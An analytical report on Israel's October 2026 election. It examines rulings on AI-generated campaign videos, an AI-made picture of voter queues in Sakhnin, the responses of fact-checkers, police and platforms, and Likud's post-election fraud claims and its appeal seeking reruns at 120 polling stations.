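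Sohlberg ruled against Eisenkot too. In July, Eisenkot had posted a campaign video, two minutes and 15 seconds long, in which he walks through mostly AI-generated scenes, many with uniformed soldiers. Likud petitioned, arguing that he was exploiting the army's public standing. Eisenkot replied that anyone can generate images of soldiers, so he had gained no unfair access to public property.

The Central Elections Committee's *תב"כ 87/26* (2026), Sohlberg's decision in the case, rejects that defence. Sohlberg reasons that Eisenkot would plainly have been using something that belongs to the public if he had hired actors and dressed them in army uniforms, and that generating the soldiers amounts to the same thing. He adds that section 2A has purposes besides equal access, namely keeping public property for public use and protecting trust in the army as a non-political body. He ordered Eisenkot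 and his party to remove the video from all their accounts and pay 5,000 shekels towards Likud's costs. The decision does not concern labelling or deception, so Eisenkot would probably have lost even if every frame had been labelled.

On 1 October, however, Sohlberg let another Smotrich video stand. It showed Sohlberg's colleague Yitzhak Amit, the president of the Supreme Court, and the attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara, as protesters being dragged through burning streets by police. Ettinger (2026), in *סולברג על סרטון ה-AI שפרסם סמוטריץ'*, quotes Sohlberg as saying that the video was distasteful and hard to watch, but that he had to decide the legal question and not the personal one. He found no legal ground for removing it and left the judgement to voters.

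Plausibility probably best explains why the two Smotrich rulings differed. Eisenkot could have met Abbas, and a viewer might well believe that he had. Hardly anyone would believe that police had dragged the country's most senior judge through a fire if no news outlet had reported it. The targets also differed, since Amit and Baharav-Miara were not running for office.

Some campaigns backed down without being ordered to. After Likud published its video of Eisenkot refusing a hug, critics said the young man he turned away looked like his son Gal, who was killed in Gaza in December 2023. Likud denied intending any resemblance but replaced the figure with a woman, according to a Jerusalem Post editorial on AI in the campaign.

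### How long a petition takes

The case over Eisenkot's video shows the procedure most clearly. He posted the video on 10 July. Likud sent his party a preliminary letter, the party answered, and Likud petitioned on 21 July. Likud also asked for an interim order to remove the video while the case was pending. Sohlberg declined because 11 days had already passed and the petition raised several questions. He ruled on 6 August, 16 days after the petition and 27 days after the video appeared.

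People and groups other than the candidate in the picture can also petition. Likud brought this case over the army's reputation, and in one of the earlier decisions Sohlberg cites, from 2015, a watchdog group called the Movement for Quality Government in Israel had petitioned against Netanyahu.

Sohlberg also had far more work than his predecessors. Two days before the vote, Ettinger (2026) reported in *פי 5 מהבחירות הקודמות* that Sohlberg had received more than 276 petitions about propaganda. A chairman usually handles 50 to 60, and the previous five together had handled about 288. A single petition sometimes covered more than 100 posts. Sohlberg decided 31 petitions in the week before the article appeared, taking urgent ones first.

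The increase is partly because it has become easy to find an offending post and draft a petition. Parties can also use petitions as a campaign tactic, because a ruling against a rival makes a good headline even if the rival's video is weeks old.

The Jerusalem Post editorial argued that a ruling is meaningless if it comes weeks after a fake has reached hundreds of thousands of voters. It also warned that if removal is the only penalty, campaigns may decide that breaking the rules is worth it. The sums involved support that warning. If Sohlberg had awarded 5,000 shekels over the Sakhnin post, which had 2 million views, the award would have been 0.0025 shekels per view.

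### Did the Sakhnin picture break the rules?

The labelling duty covers pictures like this one, which showed a place and an event in a way that could pass for authentic. Kahan mentions no label in his description of Netanyahu's post. If the picture had carried a notice of the required size, the Joint List would have had little reason to accuse Netanyahu of using a fake, and FakeReporter would have had little to discover.

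It is less clear who broke the rule. The duty to label applies to election propaganda, and Netanyahu's posts that day fairly clearly qualify because they told people to vote Likud. Channel 14 could argue that it was broadcasting news. Netanyahu could argue that he had only shared a television report and did not know the picture was AI-generated. In the cases Sohlberg had decided, the party had made or commissioned the video and knew what was in it. As far as is known, Sohlberg had not yet had to decide whether a politician must label a fake that he believes to be real.

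Section 13 might have been a better basis for a petition, since Sohlberg had used it against the handshake video even though that video carried a label. The most important similarity between the Sakhnin picture and the video is that both showed something that had not happened but that viewers could easily believe.

Netanyahu's lawyers could reasonably have distinguished the picture from the handshake video, which invented a political relationship. Many Arab towns did have long queues, and Arab turnout was higher than usual, so the lawyers could have argued that a fake illustration of a true statement does not interfere with anybody's campaign. The Joint List would presumably have answered that the picture misled its voters about turnout. It is hard to predict which argument would have won.

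An order before 10 p.m. was possible if someone had petitioned quickly. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk had published the accusation against Netanyahu online by 5:16 p.m. Cairo time, or 4:16 p.m. in Israel, which left almost six hours. Sohlberg's first reason for refusing an interim order against Eisenkot, the 11-day delay, would not have applied. Petitions against three religious parties were also under way on election day, and the headline of Walla's *עתירות, צו ארעי ותעמולת בחירות* (2026) mentions an interim order, so the system seems to have kept working while people voted.

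Proving that the picture was false would have been the difficult part. Eisenkot could answer the handshake video by saying that the meeting had never taken place, but here somebody had to show within hours that a crowd did not exist, in a town where there were other crowds. Unlike the fact-checkers, Sohlberg's committee had staff at the polling stations. Sakhnin probably has around 30 polling stations, and their secretaries could have looked at the picture and said whether it showed their building.

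If Sohlberg had ordered the prime minister to delete a picture on election day and it had turned out to be real, Netanyahu's supporters would have had strong evidence for their claim that the committee was biased.

It is also unclear how much a correct order would have helped. Assuming people voted at the average pace for the afternoon and evening, about 1.7 million voted after 4:16 p.m. and about 900,000 after 7 p.m. Many of those who saw the picture would already have seen it by then, and deleting Netanyahu's post would not have removed the screenshots. The main benefit might have been publicity, since every channel would have reported a Supreme Court justice calling the picture fake. But that coverage would also have repeated Netanyahu's message that Arabs were voting in large numbers.

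### The claim that Likud was tracking voters

The committee could respond to some claims within hours. Shortly after voting began at 7 a.m., Bennett's B'Yachad complained that Likud representatives at polling stations across the country were using an app to track who had voted. The committee had rejected the claim as false by 10:14 a.m., when The Jerusalem Post last updated *Bennett's party alleges Likud used Elector app at polling stations*.

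The complaint concerned a practice Sohlberg had banned less than three months earlier. Shwartz Altshuler, in an opinion published on 4 September, called live information on who has voted a "golden egg" for parties, which can use it on election day to encourage some people to vote and discourage others. Moran Azoulay of ynet reported in *סולברג התרכך?* (2026) that many parties complained Sohlberg was changing the rules in the middle of the game, and that coalition members were promoting a law to get around him. B'Yachad therefore had some reason to suspect that Likud would continue the practice.

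The committee had found one incident, at Moshav Yarhiv, a village in central Israel, where a member of the polling-station committee had been taking photographs. She stopped once somebody explained the rules. Likud denied wrongdoing. It said it had set up booths outside polling stations where voters could choose to say they had voted, and that its representatives inside were not involved.

Likud's explanation is plausible, and an activist with a phone and a list of names outside a school could easily look like part of a tracking operation. But the committee's denial went further than its evidence could have supported. In about three hours, it could establish that it had received one report and that the report was minor, but not what people were doing with their phones at 12,018 polling stations. Its midday statement on the ballot slips was more careful.

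B'Yachad then filed a second complaint, saying its representatives had reported somebody using the Elector app at polling stations in an unnamed moshav in the Lower Galilee. This complaint was more specific than the first because it identified the app and the region, but nobody outside the committee could check it without the moshav's name. It is unclear how the committee responded.

Like Netanyahu's side, B'Yachad went from scattered reports to a nationwide accusation within hours. Sohlberg's committee rejected that accusation at least as firmly as it rejected the claim about right-wing slips, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it was working for the opposition.

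### The police and the Shin Bet

The Shin Bet looked for covert influence campaigns run from abroad, and a police intelligence unit called Matzpen looked for those run by people inside Israel. Matzpen had been monitoring the internet for six months and planned to work at full capacity until the polls closed, according to *Israel Police race to stop election disinformation as voting nears* (Turgeman, 2026).

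The police listed several domestic tactics: creating false profiles, impersonating candidates, inventing news about parties, flooding posts with coordinated comments and making misleading AI-generated videos. Two days before the vote, they announced that Matzpen had got two networks removed from X and Facebook. Yashar had separately complained that someone had forged a public message in its name.

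The police told Turgeman that they could identify and disrupt only a small proportion of the people and networks involved, and that the practice was unlikely to decline much until those responsible feared heavy fines or prison. But they put stopping the activity ahead of finding out who was behind it. This makes sense in the last days of a campaign, when a prosecution would come too late to protect anybody's vote. It also means that the people who ran a network can start another one, so the police were doing little to create the fear they thought was necessary.

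Dividing the work by country also works only if investigators can tell where an account comes from, which is often hard. The Jerusalem Post editorial cites the State Comptroller's finding that, as of March 2026, Israel had no comprehensive policy on foreign digital influence campaigns and no authority to coordinate the response. Senior security officials had also told the newspaper that Turkey was trying to influence the election through social media, but did not identify any accounts or say whether the Turkish government was in charge.

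The Sakhnin picture fell outside most of this work. Netanyahu posted it under his own name, so there was no false identity to expose, and the police relied mainly on laws against impersonation and forgery. The police also had good reason to leave such a post alone, because a police unit that deleted the prime minister's messages on election day, even false ones, would be interfering in the election. Such disputes belong with a judge, who in this election was Sohlberg.

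Dealing with anonymous accounts, such as the Telegram channel behind the cash-truck story, was closer to Matzpen's job. Petitioning Sohlberg against the channel would have been difficult because nobody knew whom to name. It is unclear whether the police looked at the channel.

### How quickly fact-checkers responded

FakeReporter published its findings on Wednesday, the day after the vote. Kahan's article about them went online at 6:40 p.m., about 26 hours after Shorouk carried the accusation about the picture. FakeReporter may have warned its followers about the picture earlier, but as far as is known, its published verdict came too late for anyone deciding whether to vote.

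It was better timed for the argument about the results, because officials were still counting.

The Seventh Eye worked on a longer timescale. Taussig's election-day article covered a long-running campaign, so he could write it without examining a new picture. Persico's count of false narratives on television in June and July came out on 1 September.

The Whistle, the fact-checking section of Globes, worked with a research project at the Open University of Israel on a weekly column about how much AI-generated material the parties were using, with analysis of notable cases. In early September, Yuval Einhorn's column reported that Likud still used the most AI material and that Yashar was using less than before. It also covered a ruling by Sohlberg that limited Benny Gantz's use of AI-generated children in his campaign. The final column, *בחירות ה־AI הראשונות הסתיימו. מה למדנו מהן?* (Einhorn,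 2026), appeared six days after the vote and found that the parties that published the most AI material did not always get the most attention.

| Response | Subject | Date | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Elections Committee's denial | Voter-tracking claim | 27 October, by 10:14 a.m. | About 3 hours at most |
| Joint List's accusation | Queue picture | 27 October, by 4:16 p.m. | Unknown |
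| FakeReporter's findings | Queue picture and other items | 28 October | About a day |
| The Whistle's final column | AI in the whole campaign | 2 November | Six days after the vote |
| Sohlberg's ruling | Eisenkot's video with soldiers | 6 August | 27 days after publication |
| The Seventh Eye's summer count | False narratives on television | 1 September | One to three months |

The slower responses were generally more thorough, so reading the table as a ranking would be unfair. But a voter who saw the Sakhnin picture at 5 p.m. could find little except an accusation by the Joint List, a rival party that many of Netanyahu's followers would have had no reason to trust.

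### What the platforms did

TikTok had the most detailed public plan. The Jerusalem Post reported that TikTok's election guidelines, published in July, banned paid political advertising and required labels on realistic AI-generated content. They also prohibited false information about the date, place and method of voting, regardless of the poster's intent. TikTok set up an election task force and planned an in-app information centre with material from the Central Elections Committee.

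TikTok's rules on AI were in one respect stricter than Israel's labelling rules. The company said it would remove fabricated content that could mislead voters or disrupt the democratic process even if the user had labelled it, which is close to what Sohlberg decided in the handshake case. It could also show a warning on a post it could not verify, or keep the post out of recommendations, so a moderator who was only fairly sure that a picture was fake could act without deleting it.

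There is little evidence of how well TikTok kept these promises on 27 October. The Israel Democracy Institute's article on the Bennett and Lapid image cites studies in which fewer than a third of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube were properly labelled. TikTok's rules also didn't cover Netanyahu's post, which was on X.

It is unclear whether X labelled the post, limited its reach or removed it, or whether the post ever received a Community Note. Community Notes, X's main tool for this kind of problem, lets users write a short correction that appears under a post. A note becomes visible to everyone only after enough contributors have rated it helpful, including people who have tended to disagree in their past ratings. This stops one political camp from putting notes on everything the other posts, but it also makes the system slow when the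 two camps disagree about nearly everything, as they did in Israel that day. A note on the Sakhnin picture would have needed support from some contributors who usually side with Netanyahu, at a time when the main public accusation came from an Arab party.

No clear record shows what Meta did about copies of the picture on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, or whether Telegram acted against the cash-truck story. Matzpen had two networks removed before the vote, which shows that X and Facebook would take down accounts when the police asked. But removing a few fake accounts is a much easier decision for a company than removing a prime minister's post while people are voting.

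## What became of the fraud claims after the vote?

On 28 October Likud declared that parties seeking to eliminate the Jewish state had stolen the election through bribery, threats and forgery. Over the next four weeks, officials corrected some errors in the count, but nobody showed that fraud had changed the result. Likud then asked a court to order new voting at 120 of the country's 12,018 regular polling stations, mainly because party workers had allegedly kept track of who had voted. Likud calculated that winning the case might move one seat.

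### The 775 complaints

Likud started collecting reports while people were still voting. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Likud submits 775 complaints to CEC regarding alleged fraud*, the party gathered 620 reports about polling stations in Arab towns from a network of more than 1,500 representatives. By the evening, it said it had submitted 775 complaints to the Central Elections Committee.

| Subject of the report | Number |
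|---|---|
| Recording voters' details and passing information out of the polling station | About a third (roughly 200) |
| Ballot slips and envelopes | 66 |
| Identity checks and the powers of polling-station committee members | 26 |
| Violence and threats | 17 |
| Staffing, campaigning and documentation | The rest (roughly 300) |

Nearly half of the reports were about things like missing staff, campaigning and paperwork. These can be real violations, but they don't add false votes. The 66 reports about slips and envelopes come closest to what most people mean by a stolen election, though some may have been about creased or missing slips.

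Likud gave two examples. Ten sealed envelopes had disappeared from a polling station in Fassuta, and in Jadeidi-Makr the number of envelopes differed from the recorded number of voters by 11, or about one four-thousandth of the votes needed for a seat. Eleven extra envelopes could mean that somebody had stuffed the box, while 11 too few could mean that some voters had left with theirs or that a clerk had marked the wrong names.

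Sagi Keisler, who ran Likud's election-integrity headquarters for Arab towns, also accused the committee of cutting corners because he thought an instruction to prevent overcrowding would weaken identity checks. Meanwhile, the Association for Civil Rights in Israel complained that officials in Arab towns were processing voters too slowly, so the committee could hardly have satisfied both.

On 24 November Channel 12 reported that the committee had reviewed about 800 Likud complaints and found only about five substantive enough to examine further. The Jerusalem Post's *Likud appeals election results, seeks reruns at 120 polling stations* adds that some complaints were duplicates and that several recordings of one incident were used as evidence of a wider phenomenon. The Russian-language news site Israelinfo reported that some complaints came through a website Netanyahu had set up to collect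 them.

Five out of 800 is a very low rate, but it probably understates how often party workers broke a rule. Likud's largest specific category was voter tracking, which the committee reportedly regards as a privacy matter and not as a reason to cancel votes, so a complaint about it could be accurate and still not count as substantive. The five were only claims worth a closer look, not proven frauds.

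### Watching Arab polling stations

Likud had been looking for fraud in Arab towns for years. At the April 2019 election it equipped its representatives there with about 1,200 hidden cameras. Likud said the cameras were meant to deter fraud, but the public relations firm behind the operation later boasted that it had helped push Arab turnout below 50%, which suggests that the aim was to discourage Arab citizens from voting. The committee responded by introducing its own inspectors that September.

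If fraud had been inflating Arab turnout, it should have fallen once official inspectors had cameras. Instead, turnout in Arab towns rose in each of the next two elections. That doesn't prove there was no fraud, because many other things affect turnout, but it fits poorly with the claim that Arab turnout drops when voting is monitored.

Israel National News reported that after another election, the Likud lawmaker Shlomo Karhi wanted to check whether votes had been cast in the names of Israelis who were abroad on election day. Neal Hendel, the committee's chairman at the time, declined to look into it with the Population Authority because he did not consider himself an investigating authority, so Karhi complained to the police.

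The effort was much larger in 2026. Channel 14 reported that a joint Likud and Religious Zionist Party headquarters had sent about 2,000 observers to Arab polling stations. Arab citizens are about a sixth of eligible voters, enough to fill roughly 2,000 average polling stations, so the right had enough people for about one observer per station. Any large-scale ballot stuffing would have taken place in front of many hostile observers.

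### Was the turnout impossibly high?

Yair Netanyahu and other government supporters were arguing that "illogical" turnout in Arab towns was a sign of fraud, as Kahan reported.

Turnout is literally impossible if a polling station's box holds more envelopes than there are names on its roll, such as 640 envelopes for 600 names. Press accounts of Likud's later appeal mention no such station.

High turnout alone is weak evidence of fraud. In 2022, turnout was about 85% in the Haredi cities of Modi'in Illit and Elad. Rahat and Kafr Qasim, both above 70% at 6 p.m. in 2026, may have finished in the same range. If such figures proved fraud in Rahat, they would be at least as worrying in Elad, but as far as is known, Yair Netanyahu did not raise concerns about Elad.

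The increase in Rahat's turnout is a better argument for fraud, but large swings are normal among voters who often stay at home. Rahat had passed its 2022 total by a wide margin with hours of voting left. Turnout across all Arab localities had varied by almost 19 points between 2019 and 2021, and was highest when the Arab parties ran together and lowest after they had split.

People reported long queues in Rahat and Tamra, which both appear in Likud's appeal. These queues are also evidence that an unusual number of real people came to vote, because secretly adding envelopes to a ballot box wouldn't create a queue outside the polling station.

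One-sided results cause similar confusion. A polling station in an Arab town might record 400 votes for the two Arab-led lists and none for Likud, which averages about 90 votes per station nationally. The national average is the wrong comparison because people vote near home, and in a small town or a Bedouin neighbourhood the voters at one station may belong to a few extended families. Ultra-Orthodox neighbourhoods can be just as one-sided for similar reasons.

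Such a result is still a good reason to check. If three people registered at that station swear they voted for Likud, the count is wrong. Investigators could also look for votes cast in the names of people who were abroad or dead, or for a roll on which officials crossed off 50 names in ten minutes. Any of these would be far stronger evidence than a percentage on a website, and the records needed to check most of them exist.

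### The Rahat video

The best-known piece of supposed evidence was a short phone video from the courtyard of the Al-Hikma school in Rahat. According to Zommer, it shows only a white plastic table, several young men sitting beside it, and a sheikh in a white robe standing behind them. The bribery claim came entirely from the story that accompanied the video, which changed within days.

| Published by | Description of the witness | Alleged offer | Party |
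|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 14, 29 October | Observer at a polling station in an Arab town | 800 shekels for two people | Ra'am |
| Ad Kan, 1 November | Member of a polling-station committee | Fuel cards worth 400 shekels each | Joint List |
| Channel 14, title of a later episode | "Me" | 600 shekels | Ra'am or the Joint List |

Moti Kastel's report "Polling-station terror" included the first version, in which an armed man offered a bribe. The Likud lawmaker Amit Halevi said in the studio that he had gone to the school at 8 p.m. and met people who had been offered bribes. Three days later, Ad Kan presented the same footage as the start of a series of newly exposed testimonies. In this version, the armed man was one of a crowd of 50 Bedouin facing two Jews, which Ad Kan called a lynching. The buyers also wanted a photograph showing the Joint List's slip in the envelope.

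Zommer found that Ad Kan's witness had been a Likud observer. A party sends observers to look after its interests, whereas members of a polling-station committee have an official role. Ad Kan told its audience that an insider had come forward, but Channel 14's audience had already seen him appear as an observer.

The inconsistencies don't prove that nobody offered a bribe. Two men may have remembered a frightening evening differently, or may have received more than one offer. The demand for a photograph is plausible, since a buyer needs some way to check how people voted. But observers sent by right-wing parties were strange people to approach, because they were there to catch vote-buying and were probably registered to vote somewhere else. The scheme would also have been expensive. At 400 shekels a vote, one Knesset seat would cost about 18 million shekels.

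A viewer can reasonably conclude that at least one observer alleged bribery and that the video doesn't support his claim. It is unclear whether he told the police.

Channel 14 first showed the clip on 29 October, when hostility towards Arabs on X was rising sharply. Zommer reported that FakeReporter counted 9,069 mentions in hostile discussion of Arabs that day, 428% more than on election day. That implies about 1,700 on election day. Likud had made its stolen-election claim the day before the clip aired, so the claim is an obvious possible cause of the increase, although the results alone would have angered some people.

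The figure is identical to the number of polling stations whose protocols the Central Elections Committee checked. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, so the count should be checked against FakeReporter's own data. It also depends on which posts the group classed as hostile and how many of them came from the same few accounts.

### What officials found

The committee first responded to Likud's accusation on the evening of 28 October by saying it had received the complaint and would examine it, Ettinger reported. The next morning, the police said that no investigation or intelligence supported the claim of a stolen election, according to ynet's Liran Tamari and Meir Turgeman, who also reported that the police expected to close a case against Ra'am activists they had arrested.

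The police can't rule out fraud at thousands of polling stations overnight, but their statement is still evidence against Likud's claim that its opponents decided an election through bribery, threats and forgery. Fraud on that scale would involve thousands of people, and it would be surprising if the police had heard nothing about it.

Ettinger reported that the committee's review covered about three quarters of the regular polling stations, including every station that a party or a member of the public had complained about. That was 78% more than the 5,100 stations the committee checked in 2022. Staff and lawyers worked in seven examination rooms. For 350 stations, they went beyond the protocols and examined the voting material and records in depth.

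On 4 November the committee announced that it had found nothing to indicate harm to the integrity of the election or a change in its results. Arutz Sheva, a right-leaning news site, slightly overstated this in its headline, which said the suspicions had been refuted. Checking protocols is a good way to find a clerk who wrote 81 votes instead of 18, or who gave one party's votes to the party next to it on the form. It is a much worse way to find a voter who took money, because a bought vote is recorded like any other.

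The review confirmed some irregularities. The committee said it had made corrections wherever its checks showed they were needed. The irregularities were, as far as is known, errors in counting or recording, and they did not change the allocation of seats. The committee has not published evidence that anyone made them deliberately.

Netanyahu's party, Likud, then had to decide whether to accept the results. The Israeli news site Walla reported that, after discussions in Netanyahu's office, the party was leaning towards abstaining instead of voting against them. In the presidium, Ilan Bombach of Likud and Erez Malul of Shas abstained, while Sohlberg and the other two members voted in favour.

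A vote against would have made no difference there, since the results would still have passed by three to two. On the full committee, however, the governing coalition had a majority, which gave it enough votes to reject the results. Its members let them through, which suggests they did not sincerely believe the election had been stolen. It could also mean that Likud's lawyers preferred to fight in court, where a refusal to certify the results might have counted against them.

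### The Shin Bet and the attorney general

Sohlberg wrote to the head of the Shin Bet, David Zini, on 28 October and told him to investigate separate suspicions that foreign funding had improperly influenced the election. The aim was to find evidence that would support or refute them.

According to Ettinger, Zini, the head of a secret service, then asked to investigate Mansour Abbas and Ahmad Tibi, both members of the Knesset, without presenting evidence. Baharav-Miara, the attorney general, responded with a public statement against him that Ettinger calls harsh and unusual. Abbas and Tibi led parties that had just won seats, and those seats might decide who formed the government. Even if Zini had good reasons for his request, Baharav-Miara understandably wanted to see them first.

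Bombach gave Likud's side in an interview with Shimon Cohen, *Likud prepares election appeal* (2026). He alleged that at least 100 million shekels came from hostile countries and other foreign actors. He accused Baharav-Miara of inventing a rule that there can be no investigation without evidence, and argued that investigations produce evidence. He also asked why nobody should question Tibi about a reported visit to Qatar shortly before the vote.

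He is right that police would solve few crimes if they needed proof before asking questions. But they do need grounds for suspicion, as Bombach himself accepts, and a trip to Qatar is weak grounds. The dispute depends on how strong the classified information was, which outsiders can't judge.

Sohlberg had seen the information, and on 12 November he wrote that it had not yet developed into substantive evidence and might never do so, but that it required intensive investigation until every avenue was exhausted. He added that the Shin Bet and the police were working well with Baharav-Miara's office, and that he knew of no case in which it had turned down an investigative step the Shin Bet wanted. This comes from Baruch's *Likud seeks extension to appeal election results* (2026), which describes documents that Likud itself gave the court. Sohlberg's remarks are difficult to reconcile with Bombach's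 account that the attorney general was obstructing the investigation.

If the money is real, it would be a serious scandal, but it would not by itself show that anybody had cast a false vote, because parties can spend illegal money on posters and buses as well as on bribes.

### The search through the records

Likud meanwhile asked to inspect election records. By then it had narrowed its argument to the claim that party representatives at Arab polling stations had passed on information about who had voted. It said this had raised turnout at roughly 190 stations and affected the distribution of seats. United Torah Judaism supported the request. The Joint List replied that nobody had proved a flaw that could justify disqualifying votes.

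Sohlberg granted part of the request on 11 November, as The Yeshiva World's *BALLOT BATTLE BEGINS* reported. Likud could see the forms that polling stations used to report turnout, the notes and decisions of polling-station committees, and the lists on which officials had crossed off voters, some of which recorded the time. He refused to hand over the election-integrity inspectors' photographs and recordings, which only the police, the state prosecution and the committee's lawyers may receive. He left the court to decide whether any flaw could have changed the results.

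The refusal is understandable, since the recordings show people voting. But Likud can also fairly complain about it, because footage of someone entering names into an app might have been the best evidence available.

Likud planned to use the times on the lists to check whether more people voted after somebody had allegedly passed information out of a polling station. This test is sensible if it includes a comparison with similar polling stations where nobody sent out a list. Suppose a representative in Tamra sends out a list at 4 p.m., and 30 people vote in the hour before and 45 in the hour after. The list may have brought in the extra 15 voters, or they may have come home from work. To attribute the increase to the list, Likud would have to see a smaller rise at the comparison stations.

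About 15 teams of committee staff began going through the material on 12 November, with Likud observers present. Likud said it did not have all the material until the night of 15 November, three days before the deadline for an appeal, and that the lists of voters alone ran to thousands of pages. It asked the Jerusalem District Court for another week. By then it was citing about 1,150 reports of serious violations, including bribery and unlawful voting. The court moved the deadline to 25 November, and Likud filed its appeal that day.

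### Likud's case in court

Bombach led the 28-page appeal, according to Israel National News' *Likud appeals election results* (2026). Likud asks the court to cancel the results at 120 polling stations and order new votes there, or failing that, to do so at 95 of them. Ettinger (2026), *הליכוד הגישה ערעור רשמי על תוצאות הבחירות ב-120 קלפיות*, identifies the 95 as the stations with alleged tracking, spread over 41 Arab localities. Likud also alleges breaches of secrecy at 53 stations, 28 of which are among the 95.

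Likud argues that Ra'am and the Joint List gained an unfair advantage by using apps, phones and handwritten lists to find supporters who had not yet voted. It says the Supreme Court had forbidden representatives inside polling stations to send out information about who had voted, and that Likud obeyed and gave up the Elector app. Likud supports this with affidavits, and the places it lists include Nazareth, Umm al-Fahm, Rahat and Sakhnin, the town in the fake queue picture.

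Likud had spent months fighting for the right to do the same thing. It challenged Sohlberg's original ban, and the High Court of Justice (the Supreme Court sitting as a court of first instance) sided with it on the procedural question of whether he could decide alone, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Elections Committee to review voter reporting ban after High Court ruling*. The full committee then allowed tracking, but the court overturned that permission on 17 September. Likud then defended sending anonymous totals, but the judges banned this too, by two to one, on 22 October (reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Court rules party observers cannot send real-time voter data during elections*). They clarified the ruling three days later, two days before the vote.

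Likud's complaint may still be valid. A party that loses an argument about the rules and then follows them is entitled to object when its rivals don't. B'Yachad had accused Likud of breaking this rule, which Likud denied. But the charge has changed from votes that should not exist to real voters being reminded to vote in a forbidden way. If an app reminded a woman in Nazareth to vote and she went, her vote was still her own. The claim that Arab turnout was impossible now plays little part in the charge.

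The allegations about secrecy may be more serious. They include outsiders going behind the screen, people photographing slips, and ushers handing slips to voters at the entrance. A voter who gets a slip at the door can still swap it behind the screen, unless somebody else is there. Some of the people who went behind the screen with voters may have done so lawfully, because voters who can't manage alone may bring a helper.

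The Jerusalem Post explains that the court must ask whether an irregularity could have affected the results, including the distribution of seats. A change of one seat would be enough, even if it made no difference to who forms the government. Likud therefore has a better legal argument than its opponents sometimes acknowledge.

Citing an opinion by the political scientist Avraham Diskin, the party argues that turnout and voting patterns in Arab communities raise serious suspicions of prohibited activity worth at least three seats. It also calculates that if Ra'am lost 6,679 votes, one of its seats could go to Shas.

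The first claim can't rest on the polling stations in the appeal. Three seats are about 135,000 votes. The average station had fewer than 450 votes, so 95 stations of that size would have about 43,000, or slightly less than one seat. Even if each were twice the average size, cancelling every vote would remove fewer than two seats' worth. Diskin's estimate must therefore depend on an assumption about Arab towns in general, and Likud would need evidence from many more places to support it.

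The second claim is at least arithmetically possible. Spread over 95 stations, 6,679 votes are about 70 per station. If nearly everybody at an average station voted for the two Arab-led lists, in the same proportions as their national seats, Ra'am had about 190 votes there. The claim then requires that more than a third of those voters would have stayed home without the illegal reminder. That seems like a large effect for any app, especially since the committee was publishing each station's turnout several times a day and every party could lawfully send activists where turnout lagged. Ordering new votes also wouldn't in itself subtract anything, because the same people could come back and vote the same way.

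One more seat would give Netanyahu's bloc 54. Likud points out in its appeal, quoted by Israelinfo's *«Ликуд» обжаловал результаты выборов в Кнессет и требует переголосования на 120 участках*, that the bloc would then need only one seven-seat faction for a majority. The only factions outside the bloc with seven seats would be Yisrael Beytenu, whose leader, Liberman, had refused to serve with Netanyahu, and Ra'am.

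Israelinfo reports that Haaretz found no evidence of bribery or mass fraud in the appeal, and that a Likud source conceded the party knew it had none and so concentrated on apps and tracking. The source is anonymous, but the contents of the appeal support this account, since Likud would probably have used the Rahat video or the hundreds of reports there if it had thought they could prove bribery. Israelinfo also reports that people at the Central Elections Committee believe even proven tracking would not justify cancelling votes and would at most lead to proceedings under privacy law.

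Yashar called Likud's appeal part of "a relentless campaign to delegitimize the results", as translated in i24NEWS's *Likud appeals Knesset election results, seeks new vote at 120 polling stations* (2026).

Israeli courts sometimes cancel elections. The Jerusalem District Court, which has Likud's appeal, once voided a mayoral election in Beit Shemesh that the incumbent had won by 956 votes. The Forward's *Beit Shemesh vote voided as showdown looms* describes allegations that his supporters had voted several times and paid others to vote. Bombach instead cites the annulment of the state comptroller's election, which he attributes to a breach of secrecy. But the Knesset's 120 members elect the comptroller, so a few compromised votes can decide the outcome. The alleged offence in Beit Shemesh was fraud, and Likud has to persuade the judges that reminding real people to vote belongs in the same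 category. As far as is known, they had not ruled by early December.

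## Did the false items affect turnout or trust in the result?

Nobody has measured what the fake queue picture or the slip report did to the 2026 election. In earlier elections, warnings about Arab turnout seem to have brought out voters on both sides. American experiments suggest that fraud claims lower trust mainly among people who already support the politicians making them. The picture probably added little to a message Netanyahu was spreading in many other ways. Likud's stolen-election claim had more potential to do lasting damage, although about two thirds of Israelis rejected it a month later.

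### What would count as evidence

Some right-wing voters may have gone to vote because they saw the Sakhnin picture. To show this, a researcher would have to compare people who saw the post with similar people who didn't, and check who voted. The groups would need to be similar because Netanyahu's followers are unusually interested in politics. If 90% of those who saw his post voted and 78% of everyone else did, most of that gap would probably have existed without the post.

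The Joint List feared that the picture would keep Arab voters at home. Testing this requires the same comparison in Arab towns, plus some evidence that the picture changed what people there believed about turnout.

Loss of trust can appear weeks after voting ends, and the vote count does not show it. The best evidence would be a survey that asked the same people the same question before and after the vote and recorded which false items they had seen. No pollster appears to have run such a survey in 2026.

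### The 2015 warning

The closest precedent is Netanyahu's message on election day, 17 March 2015, that Arab voters were going to the polls "in droves". Opinion polls had pointed to a narrow defeat for Likud, but it won 30 seats to 24 for its main rival, the Zionist Camp.

Israeli pollster Mina Tzemach partly credited Netanyahu's 2015 victory to his election-day warning that Arab voters were turning out in droves. The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu's 'Arab droves' warning may have been decisive in his victory* (2015) reported that her surveys showed Likud three or four seats behind at noon, when he made the appeal.

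This is weaker evidence than it sounds. People who vote in the morning differ from people who vote in the evening, so a party can trail at noon and win without anybody changing their plans. The method was also imprecise. The 10 p.m. exit polls that night covered almost the whole day but showed the two parties about level, missing a six-seat lead. A gap of three or four seats at noon is smaller than that error, so it is weak evidence of which party was ahead.

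Some of Likud's late gain also came from its allies. An analysis in The Conversation estimated that Netanyahu took at least four seats from the Jewish Home, another right-wing party. It also credited him with bringing out people who might otherwise have stayed at home, and only those people would add to turnout, since the Jewish Home's supporters would have voted anyway.

The warning was one of many messages from Netanyahu. He also gave constant interviews, posted on Facebook 13 times that day and sent text messages to millions of phones. *Netanyahu's race-baiting was long-planned, not a 'lapse in judgement'* (Plitnick, 2015) describes a television report that traced the warning to months of focus groups.

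One of Likud's messages said that Arab turnout was "three times higher", which the data contradicted, according to Ynetnews' *Netanyahu says US money driving high Arab voter turnout*. The number may have come from the Joint List, which, according to Wikipedia, had reported 10% turnout by 10 a.m., against 3% at the previous election. But turnout for the whole day could not have tripled, because more than half of eligible Arab citizens had voted last time. As in 2026, the message exaggerated something that was partly true.

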